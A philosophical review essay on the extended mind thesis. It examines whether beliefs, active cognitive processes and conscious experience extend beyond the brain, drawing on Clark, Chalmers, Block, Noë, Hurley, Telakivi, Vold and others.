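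Blindsight is a stronger example than the driver, who a sceptic might say does experience the corrections but pays them no attention. People with damage to the primary visual cortex can have blind areas in their field of view. Shown a line there, they report seeing nothing, but some can guess reliably whether it is horizontal or vertical. The information affects the guess, so it is active, but the patient can't reason from it until he has heard his own answer. Block thinks it plausible, though not certain, that these patients have no experience of the line. He also mentions epileptics who had a seizure while driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, reportedly without consciousness.

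These cases are good evidence that states can be active without being conscious. But all the relevant activity is inside the body, so we need a separate argument that such a state can extend into something like a notebook.

### The self-stimulating loop

In *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark gives the example of a turbocharged engine. Its exhaust drives a turbine that forces more air into the cylinders, so the engine uses its own output to increase its power. Clark calls this a self-stimulating loop. He thinks gesture works in a similar way, and that writing often does too. Someone writing an essay may start without a finished thought. She writes half an idea, reads it, sees what is wrong and tries again. Clark argues that the pen and paper are part of her thinking while she does this.

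Otto's entry sits in his notebook until he needs it, but the writer's page is involved in something happening now. If Clark is right, the restriction to standing states is too narrow.

Turner (2021), in *The extended mind argument against phenomenal intentionality*, uses the loop to argue for a stronger claim. The target is a theory on which only conscious states are about things in their own right, while everything else that has a meaning, from road signs to standing beliefs, gets it from them. To refute the theory, Turner needs a state that is about something in its own right but isn't conscious. The argument goes as follows:

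- Occurrent states that are involved in self-stimulating loops extend.
- Some of these are propositional attitudes, such as judging or hoping that something is so.
- All occurrent propositional attitudes are about things in their own right.
- So some states that are about things in their own right extend.

Turner then adopts Chalmers's argument that no conscious state extends through perception and action, and concludes that the extended attitudes aren't conscious. On this split view, attitudes can extend only if they aren't conscious. Turner restricts the view to propositional attitudes, so it would hold even if some perceptual experiences turned out to extend.

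The main example comes from Giovanna Colombetti and Tom Roberts. A teenage girl who is upset with her parents writes in her diary that they don't listen to her or appreciate her. Writing this down makes her judgement clearer, and what she has written affects how she later thinks about her parents.

But her judgement that her parents don't listen to her seems about as conscious as a thought can be. Turner's only reason for calling it non-conscious is that it extends and conscious states don't. Someone who is surer that the judgement is conscious can instead conclude either that it doesn't extend or that some conscious states do. Turner also defines an occurrent state as one that the subject is "actively entertaining", which makes it harder still to see how the girl's judgement could be both occurrent and non-conscious.

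We could instead separate the judgement from the process that leads to it. The process of writing, reading and rewriting might include the diary, while the judgement she is aware of at any moment depends on her brain. This is enough for a split view on which non-conscious processes can extend, but not for Turner, because the theory under attack is about states like the judgement.

Another objection is that the extended mind thesis concerns vehicles, whereas what a state is about is a matter of content. Turner replies, following Holger Lyre, that vehicles help determine content. If someone changes the address in Otto's notebook, they change what he believes. Putnam's Twin Earth case suggests that vehicles don't determine content on their own, since the two women's brains match but their thoughts are about different liquids. Turner's reply still seems good enough, because it only requires that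 vehicles help determine content. The argument's weak point is its first premise.

### Whether the loop shows more than causal support

Robert Rupert accepts that people think better with paper but denies that the paper is part of their thinking. On his view, cognition is *embedded*, meaning it depends heavily on outside props but takes place entirely inside the organism. He points out that a brain can think without a sketchpad, whereas a sketchpad contributes nothing unless a brain is at work.

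According to Turner, Clark replies that some mechanisms in the brain depend on others in the same one-sided way, and we still count them as part of the cognitive system. This seems right, so the paper could be part of the system despite its one-sided dependence, but that dependence isn't a reason to think it is.

Rupert also argues that psychologists need a stable subject to study, and that they would lose one if a sketchpad became part of a person's mind in the morning and stopped being part of it by lunchtime. Clark answers that thinking can be centred on the organism without being confined to it. He adds that the embedded view makes outside resources seem to work only by presenting information to an overseer in the head. But Rupert needn't believe in an overseer, since he can say that many parts of the brain use what is on the paper and that none of them is in charge of the rest.

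One way to test the claim is to take the paper away. Someone halfway through a long multiplication will have to start again, because the intermediate results were only on the page. The girl who loses her diary will still judge that her parents don't listen to her, though perhaps less clearly. This suggests that there is more reason to count the paper as part of the multiplication than to count the diary as part of the judgement.

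Even so, the test only shows how much a process depends on something. Nobody can multiply without a blood supply either, and Vold reports that Adams and Aizawa use the circulation as their example of something that supports thinking without being part of it. The circulation can even take part in a loop where a person's output becomes his input. A frightening thought makes a man's heart race, and feeling it pound frightens him more, but few people would say that his heart is doing some of his thinking.

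The digits on the page differ from the heart because they are the intermediate results that the next step of the multiplication works on. This role is a good reason to count the page as part of the process, but Clark and Chalmers had already given a similar reason for Otto's notebook, and the loop adds little to it. Someone who thinks that a thing's role decides whether it is part of a mental process can accept that active processes sometimes extend. For anyone else, Rupert's causal description fits the same facts. Clark himself gives a causal description when other philosophers use loops between brain, body and world to argue that *experience* extends.

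### Information a person could use and information in use

The distinction between standing and occurrent states is close to the one between accessible information, which someone could use, and accessed information, which has reached her reasoning or is already controlling what she does. Block's account of access consciousness depends on this second distinction, and he changed his mind about how to put it.

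Block's 1995 definition of access consciousness requires the content to be "poised" for use. He explained "poised" as "ready and waiting", and said that someone who is poised to attack is on the verge of attacking. Being poised therefore requires more than being able to use the information. Stoljar gives the example of seeing a Tintin book on the floor. Seeing it disposes him to reach for it if he wants it, but he isn't on the verge of reaching for it. If a disposition were enough, almost any belief or perception would be access-conscious.

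On Block's definition, access-conscious information is still information that a person could use, though she may be just about to use it. Clark uses "poised" in a weaker sense. He says that whether someone believes a fact depends on whether the information is "appropriately poised for the guidance of behaviour", and he means this to cover an entry in a shut notebook. If "poised" had Clark's sense in Block's definition, all of Otto's entries would count as access-conscious.

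Tyler Burge objected that even the stronger kind of readiness isn't enough for consciousness. He described a man who imagines a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind is also working on philosophy. The man could turn to his philosophical thoughts whenever he liked, and his reasoning may be able to draw on them freely, but he isn't conscious of them until he turns to them.

Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies pointed out that when something has a disposition, we can usually ask what gives it that disposition. A pain in the leg is disposed to control what a person does, and the natural explanation is that it hurts. If so, Stoljar explains, the state would be access-conscious because it is phenomenally conscious, which would make the two kinds of consciousness less separate than Block had claimed.

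Block's revised definition in *Concepts of Consciousness* drops the word "poised". A representation is access-conscious if it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct rational control of action. Block says the old definition made access consciousness dispositional, whereas phenomenal consciousness is occurrent. He finds the same fault in Chalmers's suggestion, "directly available for global control", and adds that it might count a slug as access-conscious because a slug has some machinery for controlling whatever it can do. When he returns to the pneumatic drill example, he notes that access consciousness requires "being broadcast, not merely being available for use".

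The term comes from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that a content is conscious when the brain sends it to many specialised processes at once. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, quotes Block's older definition because he finds it more evocative. But he explains access consciousness as broadcasting, which he describes as many processes "having access" to the same information. This blurs the distinction again, since a process can have access to information without using it.

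Broadcasting is best understood as delivery. When a station announces a platform change, the announcement has gone out even if no passenger acts on it. Broadcasting a content is likewise an event rather than a disposition, because the content has arrived somewhere, even if nothing has used it yet.

Stoljar doubts that the new definition answers Burge. The words "for free use" still describe what *could* happen to the information. If Block says that some system must actually be using it, the philosophical thoughts may qualify too. People sometimes work on a problem for weeks before the answer occurs to them, so something must have been using those thoughts in the meantime. Stoljar's own definition goes back to "poised" and adds that a state is access-conscious if it is poised for rational control *because* the person is attending to its content. This deals with Burge's example, since the person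 is attending to Salisbury and not to the philosophy.

### Otto's notebook through the day

Before Otto opens the notebook, the address is accessible but he hasn't accessed it. Clark and Chalmers say he already believes the museum is on 53rd Street, but he isn't thinking so. He may be thinking that he should look up the address, which is an occurrent thought about the notebook. If he left the notebook at home, the address would stop being accessible, even though the words in the notebook would be the same. Block makes a similar point by comparing thoughts to his car, which he can use now but not when his wife has it.

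Otto now takes the notebook out of his pocket and puts his thumb on the cover. The entry is about to guide what he does, so it seems to be "ready and waiting". If the entry is one of Otto's beliefs, and being poised in this sense makes a state access-conscious, then he has an access-conscious belief about the address before he has any idea what the address is. This is awkward for the split view. The broadcast definition avoids this result because the address hasn't reached the systems Otto reasons with, and Stoljar's definition avoids it because Otto isn't attending to the address. Philosophers who accept extended belief therefore have their own reason not to define access consciousness by readiness alone.

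When Otto reads the entry, he thinks that the museum is on 53rd Street. This thought is occurrent, access-conscious, and presumably phenomenally conscious too. Turner takes it to be entirely in Otto's head, and nothing in the original argument suggests otherwise. The entry does not become the thought, since it remains on the page.

The candidate for extension here is retrieval, the process that begins when Otto wants the address and ends when he thinks of it. Inga's retrieval goes on in her brain, mostly without her being conscious of it. Otto's involves the page, and he is conscious of seeing the words but not of how he recognises them. Someone who thinks that only standing states extend will say that the page caused his thought, while someone who thinks that non-conscious processes can extend may say that it was part of his remembering.

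Otto sets off with the notebook still open in his hand, watching the traffic. He isn't reading the page, so the entry is merely accessible again, as it would be if the notebook were shut. The thought he formed when he read it now guides his walk, and it needn't stay at the front of his mind to do so. If he is thinking about the paintings when he reaches a corner and still turns the correct way, the address is guiding him without being conscious, much as the driver's corrections keep the car on the road. If he keeps forgetting the address and has to look at every corner, he will access the entry repeatedly, and his walk will be more like the writer's loop.

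At the museum, Otto closes the notebook and looks at the pictures. He isn't thinking about the address, but the entry is as accessible as it was in the morning. For a few minutes he may also remember the address unaided. The information is then in both his memory and the notebook, and if someone altered the page, the two would no longer match. Once he forgets, only the entry is left, but according to Clark and Chalmers he still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

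## Arguments that experience itself depends on body and world

Some of Otto's conscious thoughts might also extend into his notebook. In *Extended Consciousness*, Wheeler (2015) imagines that Otto's brain never retains the address, so he walks with the notebook open. When a passer-by asks where he is going, Otto consciously believes for a moment that the museum is on 53rd Street, and Wheeler thinks the page could be part of the physical basis of this belief. But the story fits equally well with Otto keeping the address in his brain for the length of the walk.

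Philosophers who think that experience extends usually start with perception. Many of them are enactivists, who hold that perceiving is something an animal does by moving around and exploring. In 2009, Clark examined three of their arguments about phenomenal consciousness and rejected them all, though he found the argument from dynamic entanglement much harder to answer than the other two.

### Seeing with a camera and a patch of skin

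Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built devices that let blind people use touch as a partial substitute for sight. The user wears a camera on the head or shoulder, and its images control a grid of small vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. Later versions use an electrical pad on the tongue. After some practice, users can judge the number, position and relative size of objects in front of them, and can pick them up. They also duck when someone throws a ball at their head.

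Users also report that the experience itself changes. The feeling on the skin fades, and they become aware of objects in front of them, which seem to loom as they get closer. Some users report seeing light, and some users of the tongue pad report the waterfall illusion, in which a stationary object appears to move. Practice helps only if users control the camera themselves.

Alva Noë argues that the character of a perceptual experience depends on how sensations change when the perceiver moves. As a user walks towards a ball, its pattern spreads across her back, much as its image would spread across a sighted person's retina. Signals from her skin vary with her movements as signals from the eyes do, so they can support something like sight. Noë concludes that experience depends on the whole loop of movement and sensation, not on brain activity alone.

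Clark replies that the loop may only have trained the brain. While the user practises, groups of neurons change how they respond to signals from her skin. Once they have changed, their activity may be enough for the experience. The devices show what a person has to do to learn to perceive this way, but she may not have to keep doing it in order to perceive.

Susan Hurley and Noë have a version of the argument that allows for the trained brain being enough. Even then, we can ask why this brain activity goes with an experience of something looming and not with one of touch. Ordinary sight and sight through the device may use different parts of the brain, so we can't tell from brain data alone what they have in common. Hurley answers that they share a pattern of active exploration that involves brain, body and world.

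This may be a good explanation, but Clark points out that it no longer supports extended consciousness. Many philosophers who think experiences are in the head also think brain states get their content from things outside the head. They could group the two kinds of sight together on that basis. Someone who studies only the brain could also explain why the user ducks and says the ball is looming. None of this explains why seeing feels the way it does, but Hurley and Noë admit that their own account doesn't either.

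Noë later gave a more direct argument, which Wheeler reconstructs. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that their eyes fed the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, it came to support vision. Noë thinks nothing like this happens in adults who use the camera, because they adapt too quickly and their brains are less flexible. Their experience has changed without any rewiring, so an internalist seems unable to explain the change. We can explain it if the device is part of the machinery of experience, because that machinery then has a new part.

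Wheeler replies that brain activity can change a great deal without rewiring. Artificial neural networks can switch to quite different behaviour while all their connections stay the same, because the pattern of activity changes. The touch areas of a trained user's brain might do something similar. Even as a mere possibility, this is enough to remove the mystery that Noë's argument depends on.

### Detail that is there for the looking

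People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, where the eye's colour-sensitive cells are most concentrated. Yet a room doesn't look grey and blurred at the edges. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, conclude that we are wrong to think we experience so much detail. Noë argues that the detail is present in experience in the way that information on a remote server is present on a desktop computer. The computer can fetch the information at once without storing it, just as we can get the colour of a curtain by moving our eyes. On this view, our experience of the room depends partly on our ability to move and on the room itself.

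Clark objects that information we could fetch gives us only a potential experience, while the dispute is about actual ones. The two differ much as an address Otto could look up differs from one he is reading. Noë sees this difficulty and answers that we can't separate the actual part of an experience from the potential part. Even a patch of a colourful shirt that you look at directly has finer parts that you would have to attend to in turn, so he calls experience "virtual all the way in".

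Clark isn't sure how to understand Noë's claim. If Noë means that we can always attend to something more, that doesn't show where the machinery of experience is. If he means that an experience takes time, the machinery may still be brain activity that takes time. Clark seems right that neither reading shows that the machinery extends beyond the head.

Dave Ward argues for extended experience from the enactivist idea that an experience is a relationship between a perceiver and her surroundings. If it is, the state of her brain can't be enough for the experience, because it doesn't determine whether the relationship holds. Some enactivists would still not conclude that experience is extended, because they think a relationship isn't located anywhere. Wheeler answers them with the example of towing, a relationship between two cars and a rope. The cars and the rope still have locations, and we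 can likewise ask where the machinery of experience is located.

Wheeler's own objection to Ward uses Dennett's example of a room with wallpaper that repeats one picture of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees a wall of Marilyns, though she can look directly at only one or two at a time. If the relationship requires her to look around, the machinery does extend beyond her brain, but she has no experience of the wall unless she moves, which is hard to believe and isn't what Noë says. If she only has to be ready to look around, she can have the experience while standing still, but her readiness could be entirely in her brain.

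### Dynamic entanglement

Signals pass constantly between brain and body in both directions, and each movement changes what the senses pick up next. So Evan Thompson, Diego Cosmelli and Noë reject the idea that perception, brain processing and action form a one-way sequence. Cosmelli and Thompson point out that even our sense of balance relies on blood pressure and the weight of the organs in the abdomen.

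So far, the body might matter to experience only because it keeps changing what the brain does. To argue that experience itself depends on the body and world, Noë adds that an experience is an activity that takes time, like a dance. He asks us to imagine that an exact copy of someone's current brain comes into existence by accident. He thinks this copy would have no experience at all, because it has no history of interaction with the world.

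Clark agrees that experience probably takes time, but he thinks the accident could last longer. If the copy went through the same *sequence* of brain states, it might have the same experience. Hurley answers that we shouldn't trust such examples, because some sequences may never occur in nature without a body and a world. Noë suggests that rolling wine over the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce exactly that taste. Clark compares this to an orchestra that can't play quite the same way without its conductor.

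He thinks this is the only plausible way to argue from entanglement to extended consciousness. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- During perception, brain, body and surroundings form a system of continuous mutual influence.
- Some experiences need a particular sequence of brain states over time, and in nature that sequence occurs only as part of such a system.
- So the machinery of those experiences includes the body and surroundings as well as the brain.

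Facchin and Negro, in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, trace the argument to a 1998 book by Hurley and simplify one of its examples. Two women who are physically alike stand in white rooms, each with a black ball on her right. An experimenter moves the second woman's ball to her left and gives her lenses that swap left and right. While the women only look, their brain states and experiences still match. Then both reach out to the right, and only the first woman touches a ball. To make their experiences match again, the experimenter has to take away the lenses and put the ball back. Hurley concludes that a person's surroundings can be part of the physical basis of her experience when she acts on them.

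However, the women's brain states diverge at the same time as their experiences. Hurley would need a case in which two people have different experiences although their brains go through the same sequence of states. An internalist can say that touching the ball changes the first woman's experience by changing what happens in her brain.

### Brains in vats, dreams and brain scans

Clark agrees that conscious experience depends only on the brain, but he rejects a common argument for this view, which is that a brain in a vat could have all our experiences. According to that argument, if scientists kept a brain alive in a tank and gave it the right signals, it would seem to its owner that he was drinking wine, though he had no tongue. But suppose the brain lacks MT, the region that supports the perception of motion, and the equipment does MT's job. The owner would experience motion, but we wouldn't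 infer that MT plays no part in normal experiences of motion. Similarly, if the equipment does everything that a body and a world would do, the example can't show that their contribution is unnecessary. If the equipment does less, we have no reason to think that the experience would be the same.

In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli describe what scientists would have to build to keep a brain working in a vat. The brain would need fluid to float in, pumps, oxygen, a way to clear waste, and a blood supply that adjusts in each region to the activity of the neurons there. For normal vision, the equipment would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's own commands to move the eyes. No computer could work out or store all the possible signals in advance, so the best way to provide them is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs to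 control. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that all this equipment together would be a body.

They conclude that we can't explain consciousness by studying the brain separately from the body. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because they accept Hurley's point that experience could depend on brain states alone even if nobody could ever separate those states from a body to prove it. A body may be necessary only in the way that a blood supply is, without being part of the experience.

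Dreams are better evidence than imagined cases because they really happen. A dreamer sees faces and streets with her eyes shut, so the brain seems able to produce such experiences without input from the world. Clark replied in 2009 that some experiences may need only the brain while others also need the body or the world, just as only some experiences involve the part of the brain that handles hearing.

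The dream researcher Antti Revonsuo goes further, arguing that when someone passes from dreamless sleep into a vivid dream, the change must be in her brain because her relation to her surroundings stays the same. Since dreams are so much like waking experience, he thinks waking experience must also depend on the brain alone. Telakivi (2020) replies in *Extending the Extended Mind*, a University of Helsinki doctoral dissertation, that similar experiences can have different physical bases. Seeing a street might depend on brain, body and street when we are awake, and only on the brain in a dream.

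Telakivi is right that this is possible, so dreams don't refute extended consciousness. But they do make it harder to argue that the brain couldn't produce the experience of seeing a street alone, and that the world must therefore be part of that experience. Enactivists have to rely on features of waking experience that dreams lack, such as the stability of a scene when we look back at it.

Brain recordings don't settle the matter either. Philippe Schyns and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they looked at an ambiguous picture that can be seen as nuns or as the head of Voltaire. They tracked, moment by moment, how the brain processed the details that favour each interpretation. But the picture was in front of the viewers throughout. An internalist will say that it caused a series of brain states, while an enactivist will say that it was part of the process and that the recordings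 captured only some of that process.

Thompson and Cosmelli add that the people in such experiments are awake and conscious before the picture appears. The recordings may help explain why someone sees nuns and not Voltaire, but not why she is conscious at all. They call being conscious at all *creature consciousness* and note that it depends on parts of the brain that also regulate the body. They give the same answer to Prinz's point about cells outside the brain.

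### Clark's timing reply

By this stage Clark thinks both sides are stuck. The world may drive the brain through a sequence it could never go through alone, but that doesn't show that the world is part of the process, and the internalist can't just declare that it isn't. To find a better reason to confine consciousness to the brain, Clark looks at how fast the processes involved have to be. He takes up Chalmers's suggestion that consciousness may need more direct access to information than our contact with the environment provides.

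Clark starts from the hypothesis that conscious experience depends on very precise timing. Groups of neurons in different parts of the brain can fire within a thousandth of a second of each other. According to some theories, this synchrony is how the brain combines information, such as a ball's colour and movement, into one experience. According to others, synchrony accompanies attention, which lets information reach the processes that make it conscious.

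He then borrows an idea from Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist. Eliasmith says that the body works like a low-pass filter, which lets the slow variations in a signal through and blocks the fast ones, because its mass makes it slow to move. A wall filters sound in the same way, which is why we hear the bass of a neighbour's music but little of the treble.

If both ideas are right, nothing that has to go through the muscles can be part of the fast activity on which experience depends. Rolling wine over the tongue affects that activity, and perhaps nothing else in nature could produce quite the same effect. But the tongue moves too slowly to be part of the activity itself. It supplies input to the brain, and the operations that produce the taste all happen in the brain and central nervous system. So Clark can accept both premises of the argument from entanglement and still reject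 its conclusion.

He treats the experience of speaking in the same way. Someone who talks feels her lips move and hears her own voice, and these are essential to what speaking is like. But if Clark is right, the processes that make her lips seem to her to be moving are in her nervous system.

Timing also gives Clark a reason to treat belief and experience differently. Otto's notebook can stay in his pocket for weeks, and it makes little difference whether he takes one second or three to find the address. Clark even allows that slow hand movements and fast brain activity can together form a single process of reasoning. But he thinks the person's conscious experience while she reasons and gestures still depends on her brain and nervous system alone.

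Clark concludes only that the machinery of experience is probably in the head, and he limits this conclusion to "standard human agents circa 2009". A future device that exchanged signals with the brain quickly enough might become part of that machinery. He says "probably" because his reply assumes that some theory tying experience to fast signaling is correct.

### Whether slowness keeps the body out

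Thompson and Cosmelli object that the body isn't as slow as Clark's argument requires. Light passes through the eye and reaches the first stages of visual processing in a fraction of the time that neurons take to build up synchronised activity. Vold makes a similar point about vision. This counts against Clark's description of the body as a filter for environmental signals in general, but not against what he says about muscles. When someone moves her eyes to explore a scene, a command must leave her brain, her eyes must turn, and new signals must come back. Enactivists wanted to include this loop in the machinery of experience, and it takes much longer than light takes to pass through the eye.

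They also say that Clark assumes what he needs to prove, because only someone who already thinks of perception as an inner event would expect fast brain activity to be enough for it. Enactivists see perceiving as an interaction with the world, and fast brain activity as one necessary part of it. The complaint is fair if Clark is trying to refute enactivism. It matters less if he only wants to show that entanglement doesn't prove that experience extends, because an enactivist who assumes from the start that perceiving includes the world hasn't proved it either.

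Thompson and Cosmelli's last objection is that Clark discusses only particular experiences, such as the taste of wine. These can come and go quickly, but being awake changes slowly, so the need for speed may not apply to it. Clark doesn't address this. The objection seems sound, but it gives us more reason to include the living body than a notebook, since Thompson and Cosmelli think the body's regulation of itself keeps us conscious.

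Another problem for Clark is that he allows gesture to be part of reasoning, even though hands are too slow to take part in millisecond synchrony. So slowness alone can't exclude something from a mental process. It excludes the body from experience only if experience depends on fast operations alone. Telakivi likewise says that fast brain activity may be necessary for experience without being sufficient. Evidence that neurons can synchronise doesn't establish whether such activity is sufficient.

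The timing reply shows how the world could cause an experience without being part of it. This is enough to block the argument from entanglement, but not to show that experience is all in the head. Wheeler (2015) doesn't assess the reply, but he reaches a similar conclusion about the debate as a whole. He borrows Hurley's observation that nobody understands how any physical process gives rise to the feel of an experience. If we don't know how neurons do it, we can hardly be confident that only neurons could. Wheeler concludes that neither view should be accepted by default, and that believers in extended experience need better arguments than the ones he considers.

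### When a device becomes part of the perceiver

Telakivi tries to provide a better argument by saying when a device counts as part of the machinery of experience. A pencil and paper that someone uses for an hour don't qualify, however useful they are. The device has to meet five conditions:

- The user no longer notices it and perceives the world through it, as a blind person feels the pavement at the tip of a cane.
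- She controls it through her own movements.
- She has made it her own by training with it.
- She has a sense of being in charge of what it does.
- She uses it to pursue her goals and make sense of her surroundings.

Telakivi calls a device *functionally incorporated* if it meets all five conditions, and argues that the camera-to-touch devices meet them. Otto's notebook probably doesn't meet the first condition, because he has to look at it and read it. Someone could therefore accept this account and still deny that Otto's experiences extend into his notebook.

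These conditions describe very well what it is like to master a device, but they are mostly about how things seem to the user and how she controls the equipment. As with the toothache, we can't tell from how an experience seems where its machinery is. If a cane seems to put a blind man in touch with the pavement, that may be because his brain has learned to use signals from his hand. According to Telakivi, Wheeler allows that a device can become incorporated in this way, but questions whether that makes it part of what produces the experience.

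Telakivi answers that experience simply *is* active engagement with one's surroundings. If so, someone who uses the device successfully is having an experience that includes it, and we needn't ask whether some further quality is present. But an internalist will reject this definition, and it would be strange if a definition could settle where the machinery that produces experience is. The account is most useful to people who already think that some experiences extend and want to know which ones.

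Telakivi also thinks that when we ask what an experience is made of, we should look at a process that unfolds over a longer period rather than at a single moment. The parts of this process needn't all be active at once, so a slow movement of the head could be part of seeing even though it isn't involved in the fastest brain activity. Other philosophers have made this idea central to their reply to Clark.

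### Prediction, culture and oxygen

In a 2012 reply to Ward, Clark gave a different argument, based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive and corrects itself when it is wrong. Clark thinks the same brain mechanisms produce perception, dreams and imagination. Signals from the world keep the predictions in check when we are awake but not when we dream. This would keep the machinery of experience in the head without any assumption about millisecond timing. It would also explain the enactivists' evidence, since a perceiver's knowledge of how sensations change with movement could consist of predictions in her brain.

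Pepper (2014), in *Do Sensorimotor Dynamics Extend the Conscious Mind?*, argues that Clark can't believe in extended minds while holding that conscious states stay in the head. As Telakivi reports the argument, Clark thinks that we move our heads and eyes partly to get signals that are easier to predict. Elsewhere he treats such movements as part of thinking, not just an aid to it. To be consistent, he should also treat these movements as part of perceiving. Pepper also suggests that waking scenes are more stable than dreams because we can look at the world again.

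Clark could answer that the movements are part of the cognitive work of perception but not of the experience, a distinction he makes about gesture. But the theory of prediction gives no reason for this distinction, so he would have to return to the timing reply or find some other difference between cognition and experience. Pepper's objection therefore makes the timing reply more important to Clark's position than it was in 2009.

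In a 2019 book, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein used predictive processing to argue for extended consciousness. They developed the idea in a 2020 article, *Attuning to the World*, where they say that arguments for keeping experience in the head usually consider only what makes up an experience at a given time. They think its parts can also be spread over time. Their example is the feeling of being at home in a familiar place, which people notice mainly when they lose it. The writer Eva Hoffman lost it when she moved from Poland to Canada. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein argue that this feeling consists of repeated engagement with the world, shaped by cultural practices, and so extends beyond the brain.

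If they are right, Clark's timing reply concerns the wrong timescale. It is about what can take part in an operation that lasts a few milliseconds, whereas a feeling of being at home may take years to form. But something that takes years to form can still be in the head once it has formed. Facchin and Negro give the example of a weightlifter, who needs barbells to become and stay strong, though her strength is in her body. Hoffman's years in Poland might likewise have left her brain with expectations that Canada didn't meet. This is Clark's answer to the argument from the camera devices, applied to a whole culture.

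They also examine an experiment that Kirchhoff and Kiverstein cite. Greek has everyday words for light blue and dark blue, while English has one word for both. Guillaume Thierry and colleagues showed Greek and English speakers a series of coloured shapes and asked them to press a button when they saw a circle among the squares. Early visual areas of the brain responded differently to the two blues in Greek speakers but not in English speakers. Language seems to affect how the brain processes colour. But the shapes appeared at a fixed rate whatever the viewers did, so there was no loop between the viewers and the screen, and Thierry's team described the effect as unconscious.

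Facchin and Negro mainly object that the argument from entanglement counts far too much as part of the machinery of experience. Suppose the two women with the black balls are in rooms that are the same except that the second has no oxygen. One woman plays with her ball while the other suffocates. To make their experiences match, the experimenter has to let oxygen into the second room. By Hurley's reasoning, the oxygen in the room is part of the machinery of experience, and so is the colour of the walls. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein themselves deny that oxygen is part of it.

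Kirchhoff and Kiverstein have proposed ways to exclude such things. One is to count an external thing only if it helps keep a person's prediction errors low over time. Facchin and Negro reply that a sweater does this, since the brain predicts a body temperature of about 36.6 degrees and a sweater helps maintain it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2023) maintain in *Commentary on “Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness”* that none of these challenges is a problem for their arguments.

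The oxygen example is hard to dismiss because it challenges the step that was supposed to separate the parts of an experience from its causes. It also makes the case against the argument from entanglement less dependent on Clark's neuroscience. Clark can use timing to exclude both the wine and the oxygen, but even if consciousness has nothing to do with synchrony, anyone who counts the wine as part of the experience and not the oxygen still has to explain the difference.

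## Why consciousness might need more direct access than belief does

Otto and Twin Otto match from the skin inward, but their notebooks give different addresses for the museum. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the two men therefore have different beliefs. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Chalmers asks whether anyone can construct a similar case for experience. It would need two women, Olga and Twin Olga, who match from the skin inward but have different experiences because of something outside their bodies.

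Chalmers reports that, however hard one tries, no story about twins with matching brains but different experiences seems to work. Suppose Olga and Twin Olga each carry a shut notebook, with different addresses inside. Nothing seems different to either of them until they open the notebooks. Their experiences then differ, but so do their brains. Chalmers adds that Hurley and Noë haven't supplied a suitable pair of twins either.

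Vold imagines two women with very poor eyesight, Olga and Twin Olga, and stipulates that they are internal duplicates. Olga has her glasses on and Twin Olga hasn't put hers on yet, so the world looks clear to Olga and blurred to Twin Olga. But glasses work by changing the light that falls on the retina, and Olga's retinas are inside her body, so the women differ internally once that light has affected her retinas. Before then, the women match, but we have no reason to think that the world already looks clear to Olga.

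An external device could in principle pass the test. Chalmers imagines a module on someone's belt that replaces some of the neurons her experience depends on. Two women with such modules could match from the skin inward, at least for an instant, while their modules were in different states, and their experiences might then differ. He sees no reason in principle why the physical basis of consciousness must stay inside the body, but he thinks an everyday process like Otto's use of his notebook is unlikely to extend it, at least in our world.

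The lack of a convincing pair among everyday cases is some evidence for the split view, but it doesn't explain why experience should differ from belief. In the foreword, Chalmers suggested that perhaps consciousness "requires direct access to information on an extremely high bandwidth". Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection carries in a given time, and he thought our conscious connection to our surroundings carries too little. Clark developed this suggestion into his timing reply, in which the body acts as a low-pass filter.

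### Whether bandwidth makes the difference

Vold argues that Chalmers and Clark's claim is probably false however we read it. They might mean that only neurons can exchange information as fast as neurons do, but computers already carry out more operations per second than a brain can.

They might mean instead that neurons can exchange information that fast only with other neurons. This is closer to what Chalmers wrote about our connection to the environment. Vold's counterexample is sight. Light brings information about objects to the eye faster than any neuron could, and the slowdown comes afterwards, in the brain. What we see also roughly keeps up with what is happening in front of us. Vold asks why a connection that is fast enough to change an experience from moment to moment should be too slow to be part of its basis.

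That is a good question for anyone who relies on speed alone, but it doesn't show that the surroundings are part of the experience. A transmitter also changes the picture on a television from moment to moment without being part of the set.

The remaining possibility is that "direct" was the important word in Chalmers's suggestion. On this reading, neurons get information directly from one another but only indirectly from the world. Vold answers that the connection to the world, however indirect, is good enough for a stream of experience that represents the world in roughly real time. Someone might also object that our eyes have direct access to the world and an added device would not. She replies that glasses have access no less direct than the eyes behind them. Chalmers had discussed the reading that stresses directness with her when she presented the paper, and he went on to defend it.

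Vold also doubts that speed would matter even if neurons were uniquely fast. The spring, gears and wheels of a wristwatch move in different ways and at different speeds, and the watch works because each part does its job at the right time. Something outside the brain could likewise be slow and still play its part in an experience. But some parts of a watch have to run at an exact rate, and if the balance wheel swings too slowly, the watch loses time. Clark was relying on theories in which experience has a component of this kind, the synchronised firing of neurons. The wristwatch shows only that the parts of a system can work at different speeds, so those theories have to be judged on their own evidence.

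Vold's last objection is that Clark and Chalmers should meet the standard Clark set for their critics. When Adams and Aizawa said that Otto's notebook merely supports his thinking, Clark replied that they needed a principled reason for keeping every mental state in the brain. Vold says Clark and Chalmers likewise need a principled reason for keeping experience there, and one that doesn't also rule out extended beliefs. Clark's answer is that a state can be a standing belief even if access to it is slow.

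This is a fair answer about standing beliefs, but it leaves out active, unconscious states, such as an expert driver's control of the car. Vold says that, for all we know, these change as quickly as experiences do. Her doctoral thesis, *Location, location, location* (Vold 2017), adds that Clark and Chalmers seem to accept extended states of this kind. They count the rotation of shapes in Tetris as one, and they also discuss a blind man who finds his way with a cane. If active, unconscious states need the same speed as experience, the reason for keeping experience in the head would apply to them too.

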